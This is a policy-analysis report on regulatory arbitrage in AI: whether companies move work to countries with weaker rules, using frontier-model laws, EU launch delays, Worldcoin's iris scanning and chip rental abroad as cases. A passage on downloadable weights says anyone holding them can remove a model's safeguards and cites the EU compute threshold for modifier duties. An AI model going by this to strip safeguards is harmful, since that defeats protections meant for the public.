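The EU has the most demanding rules for frontier models, while Canada and Britain have none. Neither income nor the number of notable models released can explain this difference, because all three are rich and each released one such model.

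The main hosts are one rich country and one middle-income country. Their different political systems could explain any contrast between them, so nobody can estimate the effect of income from these two cases.

Governments can also have strict rules without hosting a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues included the EU in their study of places with no frontier developer. Illinois has the toughest audit requirement of the three states, although the leading companies are based elsewhere. Governments without a leading developer may find it easier to be strict because they have less to lose.

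The best evidence that income matters comes from places with few or no frontier developers. The EU and South Korea, both rich, have binding safety duties for frontier models. But these duties may have more to do with market size and expertise than with public opinion. Developers are reluctant to give up European customers, so the EU can impose conditions on companies based in California. A small, poor country that imposed the same conditions might lose access to the models. It would also need specialists to judge the test results, and even the EU has few.

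India would be a useful test of this explanation. It has more people than the EU but much less money to spend on AI, and its guidelines are voluntary. If India adopted binding rules for frontier models as its market grew, while its public stayed hopeful about AI, that would suggest that bargaining power matters more than public attitudes.

### Data centres and downloadable models in poorer countries

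Poorer countries could affect frontier risks without developing frontier models, for example by hosting the data centres where foreign companies train or run them. A host government could require companies to report large training runs or to protect models from theft. The United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* shows a relatively high number in Brazil but has no data for many African countries.

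Few poorer countries are known to have binding rules for training the most capable models. The bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had not passed as of the latest reports, and Kazakhstan's strictest requirements depend on where a system is used. Stanford HAI reports that many lower-income countries have recently adopted national AI strategies, but these are usually not binding.

People in poorer countries also use models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards without the developer's permission. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the best downloadable model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as capable at cyberattacks and related tasks as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. If that gap persists, restricting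 access to a closed model delays the spread of its cyber capabilities by only about half a year.

The EU's rules apply to the original developer of a downloadable model with systemic risk, but rarely to people who modify it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, far more than removing safeguards usually takes.

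Laws on hacking and access to dangerous biological materials may therefore matter more in these countries than rules for frontier models. National income could affect how well governments enforce these laws, because police and laboratory inspectors cost money. That effect would come from limited state capacity rather than public opinion about AI.

### Do governments follow the public mood?

Like general AI laws, rules for frontier models give little support to the second half of premise 3, that governments with optimistic publics regulate AI more weakly. South Korea has safety duties for frontier models, while Britain, where people are more worried about AI, has none. China's public is optimistic, yet its government checks chatbots before release, though mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk.

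In all 50 American states, more people feared too little federal regulation than too much, yet only three states have passed comprehensive frontier AI laws. The federal government's change of direction in June 2026 is also hard to attribute to public opinion, which rarely shifts that much within a few weeks.

Public mood may still have some influence. Europeans' worry could make it easier for the AI Office to confront American companies, and American politicians may support the new bills because voters are anxious. But these effects are too small or inconsistent to predict which governments will have strict rules.

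The premise remains untested in low-income countries. They have no frontier developers, little market power and almost no recent data on public opinion, so their lack of frontier rules could have several causes. A fairer test would be whether a poorer country that is hopeful about AI chose to regulate a frontier developer of its own.

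## When it pays to avoid a country's AI rules

According to premise 4, companies move activities to countries with weaker rules. Whether a company gains from this depends mostly on what makes a rule apply. Moving offices or computers does not help a company escape a rule that covers every product on sale in a country. Moving can help it escape a rule that covers only work done inside the country, but another rich country may be a better destination than a poor one.

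### What a company can move

Suppose the company with the medical chatbot is based in a rich country with strict rules. It can move its legal seat, staff, model training, tests on the public or sales, often without moving the others. Each has its own jurisdictional trigger:

| What the company moves | Typical trigger | Effect of moving |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Incorporation in the country | Escapes the country's company law, but not its rules on products |
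| Staff | Development work there | Escapes rules on that work |
| Model training | Use of computers there for training | Escapes rules that cover only training there |
| Tests on the public | Trials on people there | Escapes rules on trials, but the results may be less useful |
| Sales | Offering the product to customers there | Escapes rules on sales, but loses the customers |

A company's legal seat is usually the cheapest part to move, because no staff have to relocate. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* gives the example of Tesla and SpaceX, which moved their incorporation to Texas from Delaware, the US state where many large companies have their legal seat. Such a move changes which law governs disputes between managers and shareholders, but not the safety standards for cars sold in Delaware.

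Staff are harder to move than a company's legal seat, but they can run a training job on computers in another country from their usual office. This lets the company avoid a rule that covers only computers in the country where its staff work, but not a rule that covers anyone who develops a model there, as New York's law on frontier models partly does.

The company could also test an early version of the chatbot on patients in a country with no rules for such trials. But those patients may speak another language and have different diseases, and the regulator at home may reject the results. Companies may have a similar choice within the EU, even though its countries share one law, because the AI Act provides for national sandboxes for supervised testing. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will exploit differences between the sandboxes.

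A rule tied to sales applies to any product sold in the country, wherever it was developed. It can also affect training abroad, because a government can keep a model off its market unless the developer tested it properly. The EU's rules for frontier models work this way.

### The decision as an inequality

A company gains from moving an activity if:

C > M + L

C is the compliance cost that the company avoids by moving, M is the cost of moving, and L is the income and resources it loses by moving. C includes auditors' fees, delays and missing features. It is zero if the company must still comply after the move.

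In a hypothetical example, a medical chatbot would earn $300 million over five years in a country with strict AI rules, before compliance costs. The country requires safety tests that cost $40 million. A sales-based rule would require these tests for every medical chatbot sold there, while a training-based rule would require them only for models trained there.

| Option | C ($ million) | M ($ million) | L ($ million) | Gain or loss ($ million) |
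|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales-based rule: move the legal seat and keep selling | 0 | 15 | 5 | −20 |
| Sales-based rule: stop selling in the strict country | 40 | 0 | 300 | −260 |
| Training-based rule: train in another rich country and keep selling | 40 | 10 | 15 | +15 |

Under the sales-based rule, a company can't avoid the tests by moving its legal seat. It must either pay for them or give up customers who are worth far more. Under the training-based rule, it can avoid the tests by training the model elsewhere, which means higher electricity bills and slower work but lets it keep all its customers.

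If the chatbot would earn only $30 million in the strict country, the company would do better to leave that market than to pay for the tests. It still would not need to move its headquarters. Small companies are more likely to be in this position, since the tests may cost them as much as they cost large companies. United Nations University says that large multinationals can afford the lawyers to deal with dozens of sets of rules, but many start-ups cannot.

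Moving its seat can occasionally help a company avoid a sales-based rule by making the rule harder to enforce. Suppose the company moves abroad for $20 million and sells the chatbot without testing it. Skipping the tests saves it $20 million after the cost of the move, but it loses all $300 million if the regulator finds out. Cheating therefore pays only if the chance of detection is below about 7 percent (20 divided by 300). Within the EU, a company's seat can also determine which national authority supervises it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue that technology companies have captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of EU privacy law.

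### The race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, governments loosen their rules to attract companies, and other governments loosen theirs in response. Inference Magazine expects such a race wherever companies can easily choose between jurisdictions. Delaware, for example, has a strong reason to compete because about a third of its revenue comes from taxes on companies incorporated there.

A race to weaken rules can start only if companies can escape a rule by moving and governments gain more from hosting them than they lose from the weaker rule. Governments are more likely to gain when much of the harm falls on other countries, as it could with risks from frontier AI. For example, a lax rule might bring a host country $50 million in taxes and wages but cause an expected $200 million of harm worldwide. If a tenth of that harm falls on the host, it gains a net $30 million, while the world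 as a whole loses $150 million.

When AI rules apply based on where a company sells, governments have less reason to compete for companies by loosening their own rules. A country with a small market cannot exempt a company from the rules of the large markets where it sells.

### The Brussels effect

Strict rules can also spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set standards worldwide through the size of its market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies sell their EU-compliant product in other countries too. In the *de jure* form, other governments adopt similar laws.

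They list five conditions that make the de facto form more likely:

- The market is large, and the companies that serve it also sell elsewhere.
- Its rules are stricter than those of other countries.
- Its regulators have the expertise to write and enforce good rules.
- Higher prices or reduced functions do not drive away many customers.
- Keeping separate compliant and non-compliant versions is expensive.

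Suppose the chatbot company has already paid for the tests and added the safeguards that the strict country requires, and a separate version for other countries would cost $12 million to maintain. If the safeguards would reduce earnings in those countries by only $5 million, the company should sell the safer version everywhere. If they would reduce earnings by $30 million because the chatbot refuses too many questions, it should keep two versions.

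The cost of separate versions depends on what the law requires. A company can easily show a warning label to Europeans alone. If the law affects a basic feature, a company that wants separate versions has to split the product early in development and maintain two systems, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". A rule on training data might require a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside the EU too, was particularly likely for medical devices and less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional.

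Their forecast predates the final AI Act, and some of the conditions now look weaker. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, so companies have less to comply with. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, argues that the amendment has damaged the EU's position as a global standard-setter. The United States is also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on it. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies have made separate versions of their services for Europe.

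### Four possible outcomes for the world

Lancieri and colleagues combine these possibilities in a model that treats AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. In a single country, the government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply with the rules or evade them. The government can tolerate evasion or respond, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies can then leave the market. The result is no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

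When many governments and companies play at once, the model has four possible global outcomes:

| Outcome | When it is likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Compliance is cheap, and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
| International harmonisation | Differences become so costly that governments and companies prefer common rules | Reviews of large mergers |
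| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | A powerful jurisdiction regulates early and strictly, and separate versions cost too much | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU law |
| Global fragmentation | Governments want control over AI enough to accept the cost of separate products | China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems |

Companies have the most opportunity for regulatory arbitrage when each country's rules apply only within its borders. A government can reduce arbitrage by extending its law abroad, but if many governments do so, companies may need a different product for each market. Lancieri describes this as a trade-off between the risks of arbitrage and fragmentation.

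The three researchers expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate where it clearly benefits them. They consider worldwide harmonisation and a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. Siegmann and Anderljung were more confident about a Brussels effect, but only for certain products and requirements. Both views could be right if medical device manufacturers follow EU rules worldwide while frontier model developers do not.

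None of the four outcomes depends directly on national income. Lancieri and colleagues even cite the United States as a possible haven, because a January 2025 executive order removed several safety measures and so may have encouraged companies to move there. The United States looked like a less reliable haven after June 2026, when the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models.

### Evidence from pollution havens

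Economists have studied for decades whether strict environmental rules drive factories to countries with weak ones. Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021), in *Globalization and the Environment*, distinguish two claims. The *pollution haven effect* means that stricter rules cause a country to lose some trade or investment in polluting industries. The *pollution haven hypothesis* is the stronger claim that freer trade will concentrate those industries in countries with weak rules. They find good evidence for the effect but little for the hypothesis.

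Some of the effects are substantial. Between 1977 and the late 1980s, changing regulatory costs accounted for about 10 percent of the change in American trade with Canada and Mexico. Canadian air-quality standards reduced export revenue by about 20 percent for the average affected plant that kept exporting. But most studies of the EU's market in emission permits found little or no effect on trade, perhaps because permits were cheap for much of the period.

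Effects on foreign investment tend to be smaller. Hanna found that multinationals affected by American air-quality rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent (described in Cherniwchan and Taylor, 2021, *International Trade and the Environment*). The clearest case of relocation is the recycling of lead-acid batteries. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose, Mexican plants recycled more of them, and babies born near those plants weighed less.

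The stronger hypothesis fails mainly because relocation explains little of the fall in pollution in rich countries. Between 1987 and 2001, American manufacturing output grew by 24 percent while air pollution from manufacturing fell by about 25 percent, a difference of 49 percentage points. Copeland and colleagues report Levinson's estimate that a shift towards cleaner industries explains 13 of those points, and imports only about 4. Most of the improvement came from lower emissions within industries.

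A newer study, *Environmental regulation and FDI* (Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix, 2026), gives the hypothesis some support in polluting industries. It covers 79,696 foreign investments in manufacturing between 2003 and 2018, and uses business executives' ratings of how strict each country's rules were. Overall, strictness had no significant effect. But in polluting industries, when rich countries' rules became 10 percent stricter, their companies made 15.9 percent more acquisitions in low- and middle-income countries. They also started 7.5 percent more new projects there, though this result is statistically weak.

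Buying an existing factory costs less than building one, and older factories are often exempt from the newest standards. That could explain why acquisitions responded more. A host country only had to be less strict than the one the companies were leaving, and they did not clearly prefer the countries with the weakest rules. A government would therefore gain little by making its rules weaker than those of other poor countries.

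Most factories stay because compliance usually costs less than moving. In American data from the 1980s, pollution control cost only 1.38 percent of manufacturers' value added. *How Can Environmental Regulation Impact Markets and Trade Patterns?* (Farber and Downing, 2021) lists factors that can matter more, including nearness to customers, the quality of local workers, money already invested in a site and related businesses nearby.

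### How well the comparison fits AI

The pollution research supports the reasoning behind the inequality. Companies respond most when compliance is expensive and moving is cheap, so an average across all companies can hide large effects on a few. ProMarket's *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated* (2026) contrasts mines, which companies cannot easily move, with technology and finance, which are more mobile. An AI company can deliver its product over the internet from almost anywhere, so its moving costs may be lower than a steelmaker's.

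Environmental rules usually apply where a factory operates, while many AI rules apply where a company sells. A steelmaker that moves abroad can often still sell steel at home without meeting the old emission limits. A chatbot company that moves abroad must still follow a sales-based rule if it wants to sell at home. The EU's carbon border charge makes environmental policy more like a sales-based rule by charging importers for the emissions from making their goods.

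Frontier AI also differs from polluting industries in where the harm falls. Lead from a recycling plant poisons people who live nearby, which gives the host government a reason to tighten its rules. The harm from a frontier model may fall almost entirely on other countries, so the host government could have less reason to act.

Finally, there are thousands of factories but only a few frontier developers. If 2 percent of steelmakers relocate, world pollution may change little, but a single frontier developer that moved to avoid safety tests could matter a great deal, and averages for manufacturing cannot rule out that possibility.

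Some early studies of pollution found that strict rules went with *higher* exports. This was misleading because growing industries pollute more and attract regulation, and governments may go easy on industries that face strong foreign competition. Researchers studying AI will probably face the same problem, since countries with many AI companies may write more AI rules, which would make it look as if strict rules attract AI companies.

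### Why a poor country may be an unattractive haven

In the invented example, the company gained $15 million by moving its training to another rich country. If it chose a poor country with equally weak rules instead, moving would cost $20 million, because the company would have to import equipment and bring in engineers. Power cuts, expensive loans and slower work would cost another $35 million. The company would spend $55 million to avoid $40 million in tests, leaving it $15 million worse off than if it had stayed.

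Electricity costs alone can outweigh a difference in rules. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. If power costs 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the company pays about $44 million extra each year, more than the chatbot's tests cost over five years. A poor country with cheap, reliable hydropower could therefore have the advantage, though moving there for cheap power is not regulatory arbitrage.

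Borrowing is often more expensive in poor countries because lenders see more risk. If the company borrows $1 billion for a data centre at 14 percent instead of 6, it pays $80 million more in interest in the first year. It also needs courts that will enforce its contracts and protect the model from theft or seizure. A government that lacks the staff to write and enforce AI rules may also lack the staff to run its courts well.

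In their research on pollution havens, Copeland and colleagues explain that polluting industries will gather in countries with weak rules only if the rules decide where firms locate, or if those countries have other attractions. Many polluting industries need a lot of capital, so they may stay in rich countries despite the stricter rules there. Training frontier AI models also takes a lot of capital, which is a reason to expect the same of AI developers.

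Access to the most advanced chips is a further obstacle. A few companies design nearly all of them, and the countries that control the supply can restrict exports to a regulatory haven that worries them. A country with no AI rules is no use for training if its data centres can't get these chips. Local skilled staff matter less for a single training run, which engineers can manage remotely, than for moving a whole laboratory.

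Even businesses that can move cheaply often choose rich havens. *Global Trends in Cryptocurrency Regulation* (2024) names Switzerland and Singapore as popular places to launch new digital tokens when other countries' rules were strict. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) suggests that American enforcement from July 2017 may have given token sellers a reason to move to European countries with clearer or less strict rules. Clear rules can themselves attract companies, which can plan around them. Some of the best-known tax loopholes were also in rich countries, including Ireland and the Netherlands.

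AI itself could make companies more mobile. Inference Magazine argues that as AI agents do more of the work, companies will depend less on where skilled people live and more on computing power, cheap electricity and favourable rules. This would remove one disadvantage of poor countries, but they would still need chips, affordable loans and reliable courts to compete.

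## How AI companies have responded to differing rules

AI companies have responded to differences between countries' rules mostly by delaying or withholding products. They have relocated work less often, and when they moved it to poorer countries, they were mostly avoiding privacy law or export controls rather than AI safety rules. A case supports premise 4 only if the rules caused the company's choice, and it supports the wider argument about global inequality only if the work also went to a poorer country.

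### Products that reach Europe late

The best data on withheld products come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. GovAI's researchers collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each release reached the EU and Britain at the same time as the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

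Of the 375 releases, 11 percent came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all. For Britain, the figure was 7 percent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent for the EU and 15 percent for Britain. The dataset contains 68 such cases, apparently counting a release twice if it was late or missing in both places. The percentages equal about 41 releases for the EU and 26 for Britain. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56 cases. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

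The delays seldom kept Europeans from using the best model available at the time. Users in Britain never had to wait for the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by overall ability. Users in the EU waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first, but European developers could build applications on it as soon as American developers could.

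Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text models, perhaps because a face or a voice can identify someone. The EU and Britain have similar data protection laws because Britain adopted the EU's before leaving. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators taking longer to clarify how the law applied to language models.

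GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the dataset, and the Commission could not enforce them until two months after the dataset ended. The Act may still cause delays now that the Commission can impose fines.

Companies themselves give the Act a larger role. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that they commonly blame it for late launches, along with data protection rules and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms. These statements are weak evidence, because a company that dislikes a law gains by blaming it, and blaming a regulator is less embarrassing than admitting that a product isn't ready. GovAI's count of 56 may be too high for the same reason, since it relied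 on public sources.

The delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either place. GovAI suggests that the companies now have better legal departments and more reason to sell widely, and that regulators have settled some open questions.

Apple's new version of Siri is a recent exception outside GovAI's dataset. In June 2026, Apple withheld it from iPhones and iPads in the EU. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple gave no launch date and said regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the Digital Markets Act. *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) reports that customers in China must wait too. China is much poorer than the EU, but both have demanding rules for digital services.

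#### Why withholding a product is not relocation

Delaying a model's launch in Europe is not regulatory arbitrage, because the company does not move any work elsewhere. These delays also do not support the idea that poorer countries attract AI companies, since the United States is richer than the EU.

Late launches suggest that rules based on where a product is sold are hard to escape. A company that wants European customers must eventually satisfy European regulators, and most of the companies in GovAI's dataset did so for most of their models. The dataset compares Europe only with the United States, so it can't show whether poorer countries received any models early.

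Since June 2026, American security policy may have limited Europeans' access to AI models more than their own laws have. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two best models that month, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone, saying it could not reliably comply. OpenAI then kept the first, limited release of its next model inside the United States. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that another delay had ended. These delays had little to do with companies avoiding strict regulators abroad.

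### Iris scans in middle-income countries

World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, comes closer to the pattern in premise 4. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, has offices in San Francisco and Munich. A device called the Orb photographs people's irises to prove that they are human, not AI. In many countries, participants receive cryptocurrency in return. The project, then called Worldcoin, used its early scans to train its algorithms.

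MIT Technology Review investigated Worldcoin's early scans in 2022, and Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects* quotes its findings. By March of that year, Worldcoin had scanned 450,000 people in 24 countries, 14 of them developing countries and eight in Africa. In villages in West Java, Indonesia, its representatives offered cash, tokens or wireless earphones and explained little about what the scans were for. In some places they also paid local officials. Alex Blania, the company's chief executive, replied that the reporters had looked at the testing operation of a young company with few staff.

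Weak rules were only one possible attraction. The magazine concluded that collecting such data was cheaper and easier where people had little money and few legal protections. Poverty would have mattered even under identical laws, because a payment worth a few dollars persuades more people in West Java than in Munich. The list of countries is also not obviously skewed toward poorer ones. About six in ten of the economies the World Bank classifies are low- or middle-income, so a random selection of 24 would include 14 or 15 of them. However, the number of countries does not show where most of the 450,000 people lived, and the magazine described recruitment as concentrated in the developing world.

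Kenya's 2019 data protection law was fairly strict, but the World companies benefited from slow enforcement. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the High Court of Kenya found that they had broken the law by starting to scan without registering or properly assessing the risks to privacy, and by carrying on after the data protection commissioner told them to restrict their work. The court also held that people who were offered tokens and given vague information had not freely consented.

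The regulators did eventually act, and those in poorer countries were not consistently slower than those in richer ones:

| Place | Action against World |
|---|---|
| Kenya | Government suspended scanning in August 2023; court ordered the data destroyed in May 2025 |
| Spain | Regulator ordered a halt in March 2024 |
| Portugal | Regulator ordered a temporary halt in March 2024 |
| Hong Kong | Regulator found a breach of privacy law in May 2024 |
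| Indonesia | Ministry suspended the project in May 2025 and told it in June to delete iris codes |
| Philippines | Regulator ordered a halt in October 2025 |
| Thailand | Regulator ordered a halt and deletion in November 2025; criminal investigation under way in January 2026 |

Kenya suspended Worldcoin seven months before Spain did. RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling* reports that Kenya's data commissioner later confirmed the deletion. The Katiba Institute, the rights group that brought the case, welcomed the deletion as proof that no technology is above the law.

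Some regulators treated poverty as a reason to be stricter. The Philippine regulator found that paying people for scans exploited their "socioeconomic vulnerability" and made their consent invalid (Damazo-Santos, 2025, *Philippines orders Tools for Humanity to halt World App operations, data sharing*). Its other grounds included a lack of transparency and the collection of more data than necessary (BusinessWorld, *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations*). World disputed the findings and said it had spent a year working to comply. Indonesia's ministry objected to scanning people with low digital literacy and residents of remote areas (Raidi, 2025, *Indonesia Suspends World ID Platform, Demand Deletion of Indonesian Iris Data*).

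Thailand's government may have helped World Coin enter the country. The Department of Special Investigation's *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026) links the companies behind the project to an agreement between the digital ministry and a foreign investment fund. Investigators found that most participants came for the tokens and misunderstood, or did not know about, the consent they were giving. By then, the project had scanned more than 1.2 million Thais. Late enforcement can let a company keep much of what it gained, because deleting a scan does not necessarily undo the training that used it or remove the lead the company built while a competitor was obeying the law.

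Rules clearly affected where World offered its token. Weiss (2025), in *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*, reports that the company kept it out of the United States in 2023 because of regulatory concerns. World launched there in 2025, after the Trump administration had relaxed its oversight of cryptocurrencies. A rich country's rules therefore delayed the token, but they were financial rules, and World had offered it in Britain, another rich country, from the start.

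A complaint by privacy advocates about Mexico fits premise 4 better. Context's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin collects biometrics in Mexico* describes their worry that people would have little protection if the data leaked, because Mexican data protection was weak and the company's privacy notice might exclude users there. Overall, the evidence suggests that World benefited from weak protection in some poorer countries and may have chosen some of them partly for that reason. However, it was avoiding privacy enforcement specifically, and it scanned people in rich countries at the same time.

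### Driverless cars in the Gulf

Companies also test driverless cars on the public, and the cars can hurt bystanders who never agreed to the risk. Chinese companies including WeRide and Baidu have taken their cars to Abu Dhabi and Dubai in the United Arab Emirates, which is far richer per person than China.

Chinese self-driving car companies did not go to the United Arab Emirates to operate without rules. They need permits there, and WeRide received a national licence for its vehicles in 2023. Dubai's government wants the cars and has set a target for a quarter of all journeys to be driverless by 2030. Several Chinese cities also allow driverless taxis, so the companies were not escaping a ban at home.

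American rules may have indirectly encouraged Chinese companies to look for rich customers in the Gulf. In January 2025, the Commerce Department finalised a ban on Chinese software in connected and self-driving cars on national security grounds. A Chinese company that cannot sell in the United States has more reason to sell elsewhere, but replacing a lost market is not regulatory arbitrage.

The contrast with World probably arises because an iris-scanning project needs many people who will take part for a small payment, while a taxi service needs good roads and passengers who can afford the fare.

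### Renting American chips outside China

Chinese developers' use of foreign data centres is the clearest case of companies training models abroad because of a rule. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions applied to the movement of chips, so a Chinese developer could generally rent computing time from a data centre in Malaysia and train a model there on hardware that it could not have bought at home.

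This is regulatory arbitrage, because the companies chose the location to avoid another country's rule. Malaysia has an income level similar to China's, while Singapore and Japan, which were also destinations, are much richer. The companies needed a supply of restricted chips and enough electricity to run them, and neither depends on lax AI laws. A Chinese company might have rented the same computers even if Malaysia had adopted the EU's duties for frontier models.

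The American controls are meant to protect national security by limiting China's access to computing power. They do not require anyone to test a model or make it safer. Their history is still a warning for any safety rule that covers only training inside a country.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the controls now depend partly on who uses the chips, moving the work to another country is much less useful.

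*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. Few safety requirements would cause such a long delay, so companies' willingness to train abroad in this case is a poor guide to how they would react to compulsory tests.

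### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

A company that only rents computers abroad remains under its home government's authority. To escape that authority, it would have to move its headquarters and everything that matters to its business. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the American AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the US president could prevent such a move and probably would.

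The argument is that a developer leaving the United States would need to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its models' weights, and that two existing laws would let the president block most of that without asking Congress. Under export control rules, carrying a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell it. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, then freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Violating either law can lead to prison.

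Redwood Research also considers whether a company could leave the United States secretly. A frontier developer would need to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time, and hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. A company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but it would lose access to most of its data centres and investors. The US government could also press chipmakers and international banks not to deal with the company, since nearly all of them depend on American technology or customers.

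It is harder to establish whether the US government would try to stop an AI company from moving abroad than whether it legally could. As evidence that it would, Redwood Research cites the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and support in both parties for keeping the industry in the country. It expects that even a move to a close ally would meet resistance.

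The US government might be more willing to let an AI developer leave than Redwood Research expects, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some chips to China and American companies to build data centres in the Middle East. However, those deals bring profits to American companies, while a developer's departure would not. The government could also reverse a chip policy later, but would find it hard to bring a company back.

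In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two models at short notice, so it could probably act against a developer that tried to move its models abroad. This weakens another objection, that export controls may not cover model weights, which would let a developer transfer its most valuable asset legally.

A developer might also move its headquarters to Europe and keep using American data centres. Redwood Research argues that Washington could still put pressure on such a company through its suppliers. Gradual relocation is harder to prevent. Engineers can resign one at a time to work for a foreign company, as the founders of the French developer Mistral did when they left Meta and Google DeepMind. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so where companies install the next generation matters more than where today's hardware is.

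No frontier developer has tried to leave, so the argument remains untested. If it is right, a leading American developer is unlikely to move to a country with no safety rules, which is the worst case for premise 4. Lawmakers would also have less reason to weaken a bill when a developer threatens to leave. The argument does not apply to new companies that start abroad, and it is little reassurance if the government that keeps the developers from leaving chooses not to regulate them.

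### Colorado's AI law

An American state has none of these powers, since it cannot stop a company from moving to another state. Colorado is therefore a better place to look for companies that moved because of an AI law. In 2024 it passed a law to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring and health care. PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that rules on AI, labour and the environment were driving start-ups away. More than 300 business leaders had complained that regulation was harming growth.

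The report's main figure is a chamber of commerce's count of 98 companies that had taken jobs elsewhere since 2019. It cannot support a claim about the AI law because the count starts five years before the law existed and includes companies that considered Colorado but never came. The area produced about 120 start-ups a year for much of the 2010s, compared with roughly 14 losses a year in the chamber's count. Start-ups are usually small, so this comparison doesn't measure jobs, but 98 companies over several years does not amount to an exodus. Governor Jared Polis said that far more companies were arriving than leaving.

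Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, is the best-known departure. It moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in early 2026, and its securities filings had named Colorado's approaching AI law as a possible burden. But companies list many possible burdens in these filings because investors can sue over risks they omit. Palantir had also moved to Denver from California only six years earlier. Florida has no state income tax, which gives executives another reason to prefer it.

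The move would also have done little to help Palantir avoid the law, which covered companies doing business in Colorado. If Palantir sold hiring software to an employer in Denver, it would have the same duties whether its headquarters were in Denver or Miami. Florida is somewhat poorer than Colorado but rich by world standards.

Companies' threats to leave Colorado may have had more effect than actual departures. Blake Scholl, whose company Boom Supersonic builds aircraft near Denver, told the Journal "We might leave" and said Texas and North Carolina were keen to have it. Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the AI law, called such threats "a scare tactic". In May 2026, lawmakers introduced a bill to replace the law with a narrower one that would start later and give accused companies time to correct violations. But Elon Musk's company xAI had also sued over the law, and the federal Justice Department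 had joined the case in April, so it is unclear how much the fear of relocation contributed.

### Argentina and El Salvador as havens

A few governments advertise light rules to attract AI companies. Envisioning's *AI Regulation Haven* (2026), a glossary entry from a technology research institute, cites as an example a 2026 proposal from Javier Milei's government in Argentina. The proposal would offer exemptions from AI regulation, create a legal form for "non-human" corporations, and let shareholders choose which company law applies to them.

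Two of these three offers concern a company's legal seat, which is the part that costs least to move. Argentina could therefore attract many registrations without gaining a laboratory or a data centre.

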